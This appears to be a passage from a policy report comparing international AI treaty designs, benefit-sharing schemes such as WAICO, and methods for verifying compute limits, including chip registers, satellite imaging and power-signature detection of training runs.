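The proposals set very different compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found figures from 10²¹ FLOP, in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. Belfield proposes 10²⁶, which is 100,000 times the lowest figure. He estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent story. Miotti and Wasil's threshold would therefore cover many models that pose no danger, while Belfield's might miss a smaller but dangerous model.

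No fixed number would work for long. Ho and colleagues cite research which found that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a level of ability takes C₀ today, then after t years it takes about

C = C₀ × 10^(−t/2).

An ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need only 10²⁴ in four years, far below Belfield's threshold. If that ability were dangerous, governments would have to keep lowering their limits to control it. But Belfield expects his threshold to rise, so that it continues to affect only the few largest training runs and keeps regulators' attention on whatever is new.

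The same trend makes a prohibition less effective the longer governments delay it. In the July 2026 version of their draft, Scher and colleagues still describe it as technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP starting in late 2027 would allow roughly what a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed in late 2025, when MIRI published the draft.

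### What industry leaders have asked for

Well-known figures in the industry have supported parts of these designs, usually in general terms. Amodei asked the Security Council for measures such as better verification and incident reporting. His requests would fit almost any of the designs because, as reported, they do not specify who would inspect or what would happen after a breach. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that he favoured an international research centre for the most advanced AI and a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in 2023 that governments should consider a global body for AI similar to the IAEA.

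All three have ties to companies that an agency would regulate, but those companies could also benefit from it. They already spend money on testing and security, and an agency's rules would require new competitors to do the same. A company that wants to be careful also has reason to support rules that slow its rivals. Amodei has long argued for keeping advanced chips from China, and those controls would hold back his Chinese competitors whether or not the controls improved security.

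The size of this advantage depends on the threshold. At 10²⁶ FLOP, Belfield expects compliance to cost only a small fraction of what a developer spends on a model, and small companies would not be covered. At 10²¹ FLOP, some universities and start-ups would need permission for their work, and the largest companies could most easily afford the paperwork.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who must comply | What triggers a duty | Who checks | What follows a breach | Form |
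|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Governments and, through them, developers | Significant global risk; no figure | Governments themselves, auditors or inspectors | Possible loss of trade, technology or chips | List of options |
| Trager and colleagues | Governments, which license companies | For example 10²⁴ FLOP or 1,000 chips | National regulators, whom the IAIO audits | Loss of certificate and trade | Detailed sketch |
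| Belfield | Governments, large developers and data centres | About 10²⁶ FLOP | National institutes, later the agency | No new advanced chips | Sketch in phases |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Developers, including state projects, and cloud companies | A compute threshold, then unacceptable risk | Public institutes and private auditors | A pause; no stated penalty for a state that refuses | List of provisions |
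| Miotti and Wasil | Developers | 10²¹ FLOP | A new international organisation | Enforcement by that organisation | Draft treaty |
| Scher and colleagues | Developers, chip owners and researchers | Monitoring at 10²² FLOP, ban at 10²⁴ | A technical body that tracks chips and their use | Legal prohibition | Draft agreement |

Only the strictest proposals come with a developed legal text. MIRI's agreement is more than fifty pages long with its appendices. Miotti and Wasil also wrote their proposal as a treaty, as did Tolga Bilge, whose draft would ban training runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These are all private drafts, and no government has negotiated them. MIRI calls its annotated treaty preliminary and says its staff are not policy experts.

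The milder designs might be easier for governments to accept, but they are harder to draft. A treaty can state a compute limit in one line, whereas a certification scheme has to define adequate regulation for countries with very different legal systems, and a conditional treaty has to define unacceptable risk.

States might not need to settle everything in one agreement. MIRI points out that separate treaties created the IAEA, the non-proliferation rules and the limits on American and Soviet arsenals. Belfield's plan likewise has one agreement for the agency and another for chips.

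### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a South Korean company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to sell it in fifty countries. Training takes about 58 days on 50,000 chips of the speed assumed above. Suppose also that the finished model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, but nobody knows this yet.

Under certification, the company applies to the South Korean regulator before it starts. The regulator checks the plan, the hardware and the risk assessment. If the tests reveal the danger, the regulator can refuse a licence or demand safeguards. If the tests miss it, the company can sell the model in all the member countries, because South Korea has a certificate. The IAIO might later find that the regulator had been careless and withdraw the certificate. By then people would have used the model for months, and the sanction would also hurt South Korean companies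 that had done nothing wrong.

Under the conditional treaty, the South Korean institute tests the model during training. If it tests every two weeks, it can run about four tests before training ends. If the second test reveals the ability, South Korea must order a pause while half the compute is still unused and before any of the fifty countries has received the model. But if every test misses the danger, the model goes on sale, as it would under certification.

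Under MIRI's agreement, the company cannot begin, because its plan is 100 times the limit. This prevents any danger from the model, including danger that no test would have found. But the agreement would also block a harmless model, which the two milder systems would have allowed, and fifty countries would lose whatever good it might have done in their hospitals and schools.

The outcomes also differ if South Korea ignores the rules. Under certification, its companies lose their customers in member countries but can still sell to the rest of the world. The conditional treaty requires a pause but names no penalty for a government that refuses to order one. Under MIRI's annotated treaty, South Korea could face an attack on its data centres.

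## How would access, benefits and economic shocks be shared?

Most of the safety designs ask every member to accept rules on training frontier models, yet few countries have a company able to train one. Countries such as Kenya or Indonesia might reasonably see such rules as a way to keep today's leaders ahead. They would have more reason to join if membership also gave them dependable access to good models, or help when AI puts their people out of work.

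### The June 2026 export restriction

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, was for a limited group of customers. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The order came from the Commerce Department (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

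Anthropic switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans, instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), described the controls as Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. They were the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

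The order cited national security but gave little detail. Anthropic understood that officials thought someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and replied that the flaws it had been shown were minor and that other public models could find them too. By 1 July the department had lifted the controls, still without explaining them, and Anthropic had restored access (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

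The damage was limited because the model was three days old and Anthropic's older models kept working. A foreign tax office that had relied on Fable for a year would have lost it just as suddenly, with no right to notice or an appeal.

Some customers changed supplier. The AI Central blog post *Tug-of-War* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the ban. It also says that on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, the Chinese share of American firms' use rose from about 11 percent before February to over 30 percent. The ban can explain only part of this rise, since the comparison starts months before the ban and the Chinese models cost 60 to 90 percent less.

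Changing supplier may also replace one dependence with another. China was itself considering limits on foreign access to its models, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). Open-weight models reduce this risk because downloaded copies keep working, but those copies fall behind newer models.

A treaty could require notice before a cut-off, as well as some kind of review. Governments would almost certainly insist on a national security exception, as they did in the GATT in 1947, and the United States would have invoked it in June. A promise of access is therefore worth much more to a country with a second source of supply.

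### Buying access together

Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative alongside their standards body. It would buy or commission models and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. Member states and international development programmes would fund it, and existing developers would provide much of the technology. The Collaborative would also pay for training and infrastructure, since many countries couldn't use a model even if they had one.

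One precedent is Gavi, which pools donors' money to buy vaccines in bulk for poorer countries. Gavi has also used advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a vaccine that does not exist yet if it meets agreed standards. An AI fund could, for example, promise to buy a set amount of access to a medical assistant if it passes a test in Hausa. A developer would then know it had a paying customer before spending money on the Hausa version.

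Ho and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that governments could offer access in return for stricter regulation or for limits on military AI. The Collaborative's models might also help members find weaknesses in their power grids and hospital networks before attackers do.

The IAEA's fuel bank, another precedent they cite, is more like insurance. The agency keeps low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and a member in good standing can buy some if its normal supply fails for reasons outside the market. An AI version would need a copy of a model's weights, and computers to run the model, outside the supplier's country. Developers guard their weights more closely than almost anything else they own. The reserve would also need a new model every few months to stay near the frontier, whereas stored uranium remains useful for years.

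The global fund that the UN's Advisory Body proposed in 2024 had a more modest aim. It would collect money and donated resources from governments and companies, and use them to provide shared computing, data, testing tools and models suited to local needs. Recipients would not have to accept limits on training AI models in return. UN members did not adopt the fund, but Guterres called for a $3 billion version at the AI summit in India in February 2026. That could pay for a good deal of skills training and some shared computing, but voluntary donors can stop giving at any time.

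### Building a model together

Middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, could also try to build their own model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems or be weakened by doing without them. The paper listed being cut off among the dangers of dependency seven months before the Fable order.

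Their case for sharing rests on the way the costs arise. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but training costs the same whether ten countries use the result or one does. They estimate that the most expensive training run cost $0.48 billion in 2025 and that this figure will grow 2.4-fold each year, so that in 2028 it would be

0.48 × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion.

The leading compute cluster, which they put at $3 billion in 2025 with growth of 1.9-fold a year, would cost

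3 × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion.

Ten equal partners would therefore pay about $2.1 billion each for the cluster. These are rough figures, and the training estimate leaves out salaries. Another forecast cited in the paper puts a single cluster in 2028 at hundreds of billions of dollars, which most of the intended partner countries could not afford. Even on the paper's own figures, Guterres's $3 billion would pay for only about half of a leading cluster in 2026.

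Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and might receive rights to use the model in proportion to their contributions, an arrangement adapted from CERN. This would suit Germany or South Korea, but a poor country with little to contribute would get little access unless the partners also subsidised it.

The plan would reduce dependence on the United States less than its authors hope. They acknowledge in their notes that it assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it sold by American companies. The US government could respond by blocking chip sales to the project. This would disrupt the project more slowly than the Fable order did, because chips already delivered would keep working. The evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. The authors say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China,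 but this includes people who left for California years ago and may not want to return.

Downloading open-weight models and adapting them would be cheaper. The paper's objections are that licences restrict some uses and that security agencies will probably stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models. The second objection is stronger, but the paper puts the lag behind closed models at three months in one place and more than six in another. Either lag may be acceptable to a ministry that wants to translate documents or answer citizens' questions.

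The project would also add another developer to the race. Abecassis and colleagues think it could compete on reliability and encourage others to be careful. Ho and colleagues say a neutral coalition with strong technology could make falling behind less alarming for a country. Both effects are possible, but American and Chinese companies might equally react to a new rival by working faster, and the blueprint does not require its members to promise to stop if a model proves dangerous.

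### Who would pay for lost jobs?

If a call centre in Manila replaces its staff with an American AI model, the Philippines loses wages and income tax while much of the profit goes to the United States. Abecassis and colleagues warn of this pattern and want countries to have cheap access to a joint model so that they keep more of the gains. That would help firms that use AI, but not necessarily the workers they dismiss.

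The Geotechnology Stability Board that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed would watch for sudden disruption. In the version in Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), experts from national regulators and international standards bodies would assess system-wide weaknesses and coordinate crisis responses, working closely with the large technology companies. The board would operate alongside a scientific panel and an arms-control regime for the United States, China and their largest companies.

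Its financial counterpart, the Financial Stability Board, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its decisions are not legally binding, so it relies on these members to carry them out. Each year it lists the banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. An AI board could similarly name the developers and cloud companies on which too many hospitals or banks rely. Regulators could then require those hospitals and banks to keep a substitute ready, which would have been useful in June 2026.

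It would do much less for the workers in Manila. Eurasia Group's outline mentions pooled resources but doesn't identify a source of funding, and it justifies the board mainly by the danger that rogue groups will use AI as a weapon. The board might predict a wave of unemployment, but someone else would have to pay for the response.

Proposals and precedents for sharing the money do exist, though none was designed to go with a safety regime.

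- In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as profits above 1 percent of world output. That would now be more than $1 trillion a year. A promise about such remote profits costs a company almost nothing today, which makes it easier to sign. But people could lose their jobs long before any company earned that much.
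- More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on the outline of a tax reform that would give countries a claim on the profits of very large companies that sell there, even without an office. The claim would cover a quarter of any profit above 10 percent of sales. A company with sales of €100 billion and a profit of €30 billion would have 0.25 × (30 − 10) = €5 billion divided among its markets for them to tax. The treaty is not in force, and the Trump administration disowned the deal in January 2025. A developer that makes losses would owe nothing.
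- The EU has a fund that helps member states retrain workers after large layoffs, including those caused by automation. It depends on a common budget and on political ties that a worldwide regime would not have.

The tax reform is the most practical model for raising money, because it taxes ordinary profits through existing tax offices. But it would give the largest sums to the countries where companies sell the most, which are not always the ones that lose the most jobs. A regime would still need a rule for moving some of the money to the countries with the largest job losses.

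### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than any other government in creating an institution centred on access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Chinese business news service Yicai reported that eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia. Membership had reached 38 by 19 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). No G7 or EU country had signed.

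According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement describes an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the body's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Russian business site Klerk.ru also lists joint research and teaching, help with aligning national strategies, and the use of AI in industry and medicine.

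WAICO therefore looks more like a development and standards body than an inspectorate. None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect a developer, limit a training run or punish a member, and none gives a budget or voting rules. Wider access is a stated aim, but the accounts do not specify who must supply the models and compute, or at what price. At the first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for all countries to have affordable access to models and compute, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

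China was the first country to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia accepted it in November. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, though this may be only the date of Russia's decree.

At the opening of the conference, Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the Global South. Guterres said at the same event that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. His remark supports wide participation more clearly than it supports Chinese leadership. Still, WAICO gives many countries a founding role in an AI institution, while the American-led alternative mostly reserves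 that role for states that can contribute to the supply chain.

That alternative is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure minerals, energy, chips and advanced manufacturing for AI. It had 24 members by the end of June 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI. The letter urged them to "choose deliberately" and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (*China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides*, 2026). A Chinese spokesman answered that every country may choose its own partners (Sajid, *China says nations free to choose AI models*, 2026).

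Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. AI Central argues that this is not a formal contradiction, because Pax Silica deals with physical supplies and WAICO with standards and training. A US official quoted in the August reports doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in both. The worry makes some sense for chips, since a member could pass restricted hardware to China, but it is harder to see what harm a joint course for regulators would do.

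It is too early to tell whether American pressure has worked. At least eight of WAICO's nine additional members had signed more than two weeks before the letter became public, although Stanciuc says the growth came just as Washington told countries to choose. La Verità still counted 38 members in November. China has since invited the EU, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, and its ambassador in Washington has publicly invited the United States (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*).

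### Would access buy restraint?

The schemes offer different things, and most ask for little restraint in return.

| Scheme | What a member would get | Who would pay | What it would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Models, training and infrastructure | Member states and development programmes | Possibly safety rules or limits on military AI |
| UN global fund | Shared computing, data and tools | Voluntary donors | No limits on training |
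| Joint model | Rights to a frontier model | Members, roughly in proportion to their rights | A contribution and security rules |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | Warnings and help in a crisis | Not stated | Cooperation with the board |
| WAICO | Cooperation on technology, standards and training | Not stated | No published limits on training |

WAICO makes it harder for anyone else to trade access to AI for safety commitments. If a country can get capable open-weight models from China without accepting safety rules, a Western-led fund has to offer something better, such as stronger models, or money for computers and electricity. This competition would benefit poorer countries, but it would also make it harder to ask them for restraint.

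Most countries would give up little by agreeing to the rules. A rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP forbids nothing that Kenya or Laos is likely to do in the next few years. Their agreement would still be useful, because a developer trying to escape the rules could otherwise build its data centre there, and because their governments could refuse to buy uncertified AI. A modest offer might be enough to secure it. The United States and China would have to restrain themselves the most, but they already have the models, so an offer of access would give them little reason to join.

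Wider access can also spread the abilities that the regime is meant to contain. Ho and colleagues point out that users can imitate a model by studying its answers, and that a system able to defend a country's networks could also help someone attack them. To reduce these risks, an operator can keep the weights on a secure server and give different users different versions, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. This is safer than handing out copies because the operator can watch for misuse and close accounts. But Anthropic said after the June order that perfect protection against jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer.

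Ho and colleagues also consider excluding states likely to use AI for violence, or requiring members to join a safety regime before they receive anything. Either condition would reduce the danger but turn away some of the countries that access was supposed to attract. A Western-led Collaborative would probably exclude Russia and Iran, for instance, which already belong to WAICO.

The benefits might also fail to arrive. Ho and colleagues concede that access is only a small part of the problem for many countries and that the money might do more good in other development programmes. Unlike a vaccine, which works once given, an AI assistant in a clinic needs power, a connection and trained staff every day. As with the nuclear bargain, members could take on duties immediately but receive the promised technology late or never.

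Negotiators could reduce that risk by making the treaty take effect only after donors had paid into the fund. They could also decide in advance what happens when a supplier cuts off access, as the United States did in June. Making the supplier's government pay for a substitute would be better than releasing the other members from their safety duties, which would punish the supplier but make everyone less safe. However, Washington would be unlikely to sign a treaty that charged it for using its own export controls.

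## Could inspectors detect a breach?

A government could accept limits on training in return for money or access and then break them in secret. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) write that rules should ideally ban dangerous AI itself, but that people understand the dangers too poorly to draft such a ban. They settle for checking that nobody uses AI chips for prohibited large training runs. Such runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and both are easier to detect than a dangerous ability.

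*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must establish that a developer's account of a training run is true, that the run complied with the rules, that the declared chips were not used for anything else, and that nobody has a large group of undeclared chips. A government that wanted to cheat would try to evade the weakest check, as Iraq did when it built its secret enrichment plants.

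### What could inspectors observe?

Chip production is the easiest stage to watch because so few companies take part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. According to Belfield, each good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three.

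Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further research. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had found the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, though it had looked only for the largest sites.

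A developer also keeps records of each training run, normally including copies of the weights saved at intervals. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them with the declared data and code. If the result differed by more than small calculation errors, the record would be false. Developers would not want to hand over their weights and data, so inspectors would do the work on computers that both sides had checked. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such methods as plausible but in need of research.

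Finally, inspectors can test finished models. Baker and colleagues point out that testing a company's public products would miss any model it uses only internally, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the inspectors' questions. Inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one the company runs for its customers. A full mathematical proof of this can take minutes for each answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts this to milliseconds by checking a sample of the calculation, though the result is less certain.

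### IAEA tools and their AI equivalents

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and discusses three at length. She is most optimistic about a database of public information. Twice a day, the IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts then confirm or discard it. Researchers wouldn't need anyone's permission to build an AI version covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, but it would contain only information that somebody had made public.

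Krawec considers voluntary reporting moderately feasible. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests, and they could add their compute use or the results of outside audits. She gives the lowest rating to a hardware inventory, a list of every chip and server in a data centre, because no international body has the authority to demand one. A body with that authority could keep the lists confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

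The table extends Krawec's comparison to other parts of the IAEA's routine. Its information on the state of the technology comes mainly from Ansari and from Baker and colleagues.

| IAEA tool | Nearest AI equivalent | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Database of model releases, research and chip shipments | Exists in part, for example Epoch's lists of chip owners and large data centres |
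| Voluntary reports | System cards and similar reports | Exist, but developers choose what to include |
| Satellite images | The same | Exist, and work for large sites |
| Visits by inspectors | Visits to data centres and chip factories | Possible now, but no international body has the right |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of a data centre's hardware | Proposed |
| Records of shipments | Register that follows each chip from the factory | Proposed; needs engineering but no new science |
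| Calculation of missing material | Comparison of the chips' total computing time with the declared work | Proposed |
| Measurements and samples | Power sensors and monitors of network traffic | Prototype sensors; network monitors only as designs |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras and server cases that show tampering | Cameras exist; suitable cases need development |
| Swipes for uranium particles | No close equivalent | None |

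AI inspectors would depend more on people than nuclear inspectors do, because a finished calculation leaves no residue like the uranium particles that inspectors found at Iranian sites years after the work there had ended. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology and could start soon. They cannot say how well either would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are.

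Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. One example is a meter inside each chip that counts the chip's operations. He cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that installing the new chips in enough data centres would take another four years. If the companies had started at the end of 2026, inspectors could not rely on such meters before about the middle of 2032.

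A chip register could come sooner. To check where a chip is, a server would send it a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is nearby. Ansari reports that a few dozen servers around the world might be enough, costing less than $1 million over several years.

### A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Belfield's design, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The run needs

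10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 10 megawatts (MW), which is one kilowatt per chip. The run therefore uses about 69 million kilowatt-hours however many chips share the work, roughly as much as 6,500 American homes use in a year.

| Chips | Time for the run | Power | What the building looks like from outside |
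|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW | A very large site with its own heavy power supply |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 79 years | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

At this limit, the physical evidence helps inspectors. A developer that wants the model within a year needs about 8,000 chips or more, and one with 1,000 chips would finish long after its rivals had moved on to newer models. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a cooling tower would make the 10 MW site stand out. The site's equipment would fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

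Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence for a limit of 10,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the program's results apply only to buildings that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. The million or so chips missing from the ownership records would be enough for ten sites of that size.

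Detection depends on access as well as size. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) divides methods into those a government can use from abroad and those that need the suspected country's consent or special hardware. Satellite imaging needs no consent. Aircraft can carry better cameras, but a country can close its airspace to them, and getting electricity records requires the power company's help.

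Inspectors also could not tell from a satellite image what the computers were doing. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and many of them do no AI training. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, which also use a lot of power day and night. Inspectors could visit this many places, since the IAEA has more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards. Once there, they would need a way to check what the computers were being used for.

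### Telling training from other work

During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power use rises and falls with the cycle. The pattern is much less regular when a data centre runs finished models for customers, because requests arrive at different times.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect the rhythm of AI training. In simulated five-minute recordings, their method recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. They also tried eight ways of disguising training. The most effective one escaped detection in 13 percent of runs monitored for a day, but in small tests it required 93 to 267 percent more compute to achieve the same result. At that rate, a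 29-day run on 100,000 chips would take between 56 and 106 days.

All the power data came from a computer model, with no measurements from a real data centre. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. The study allowed a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per site per day, so an agency watching 500 sites could expect one false alarm every two days. Inspectors could probably cope with that if they asked questions about each alarm before accusing anyone.

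In a separate experiment for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew during permitted work and built a detector that flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second recordings of forbidden training, even when he disguised the training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the detector depends on an honest first recording. An operator who corrupted that recording could blind the detector without setting off an alarm. Inspectors can expose some of these failures by running known training on the chip and checking whether the detector flags it.

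Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters and ran on a single chip, so nobody knows how well the method would work in a large data centre. False alarms would be a bigger problem there. If 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to watch a small sample of chips or combine the signals from many.

Inspectors might also examine the data that moves between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a device that would copy this traffic so that inspectors could later compare it with the declared work, but the device is still only a schematic design. Ansari argues that all of this equipment should reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, so that inspectors know when to ask questions, but that none of it has to be tamper-proof.

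### Why a fixed limit ages

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, but the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, it will be one-ninth as much after two years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it will be one thirty-sixth as much.

Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The low end is close to the rate Ho and colleagues cite, which is tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. The table applies three rates to an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, assuming the same chips and another 29-day run.

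| Fall each year | Compute needed after two years | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11,000 | 11 MW |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,800 | 2.8 MW |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 28 | 0.03 MW |

At the threefold rate, the power needed by a site that uses 100 MW today would fall to 10 MW in a little over two years. At the sixfold rate, this would take about 15 months. Satellite detection becomes unreliable at 10 MW. Newer chips would shorten both periods because they do more work with the same power.

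The highest estimate probably does not hold for every ability over several years. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024. If the highest estimate had applied since then, someone could now match V3 with less than half the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, which is hard to believe. But even at the low estimate, governments would have to revise a limit every year or two, and nobody can tell them in advance how far to lower it.

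A treaty could make its compute threshold easier to revise by letting a technical committee update it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) points out that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without a full vote in Parliament. Each reduction would bring in more sites, though. A 2023 estimate counted at most 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, far too many for regular visits.

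Governments might instead try to slow the research that reduces the compute needed for training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight limits on compute would slow this research dramatically, and such limits would also hold back a good deal of harmless research.

Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep a given ability from everyone forever, but think it can give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build the same thing. This aim is more modest than the IAEA's and fits Belfield's rising threshold better than a permanent ban at a fixed one.

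As the limit falls, the search for hidden sites fails first. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors can keep watching chips they already know about and follow new ones from the factory, whatever the limit is. Governments therefore have good reason to start a chip register early, while a dangerous training run still needs a large building. Chips that escaped registration would grow old, and their owners could not openly replace them.

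### Copied weights and open-weight models

Counting chips would never reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium, by contrast, leaves the store 8 kg short. The copy is also easy to carry, since the weights of a model with a trillion parameters fit on a portable drive. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in chips, or monitors on the network, could confirm that the weights stay encrypted and that only approved chips can decrypt them, which would make theft harder.

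Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the Hugging Face platform had more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run the smaller ones on ordinary computers. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with far too little further training to reach any compute limit. Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the Commission's guidelines base this mainly on the compute used.

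Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks government restrictions on open-weight models would push users towards unsupervised copies and leave poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. He would rather build checks into the chips that run the models. This could work in data centres that buy new hardware, but it would do little about the older chips and home computers already in use.

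Inspectors can download and test open-weight models without the developer's permission. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest matching every published model to a training run that inspectors have verified. A model without a match would point to an undeclared run. The method would miss a model that a government trained in secret and kept for its own use.

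### Abilities added after training

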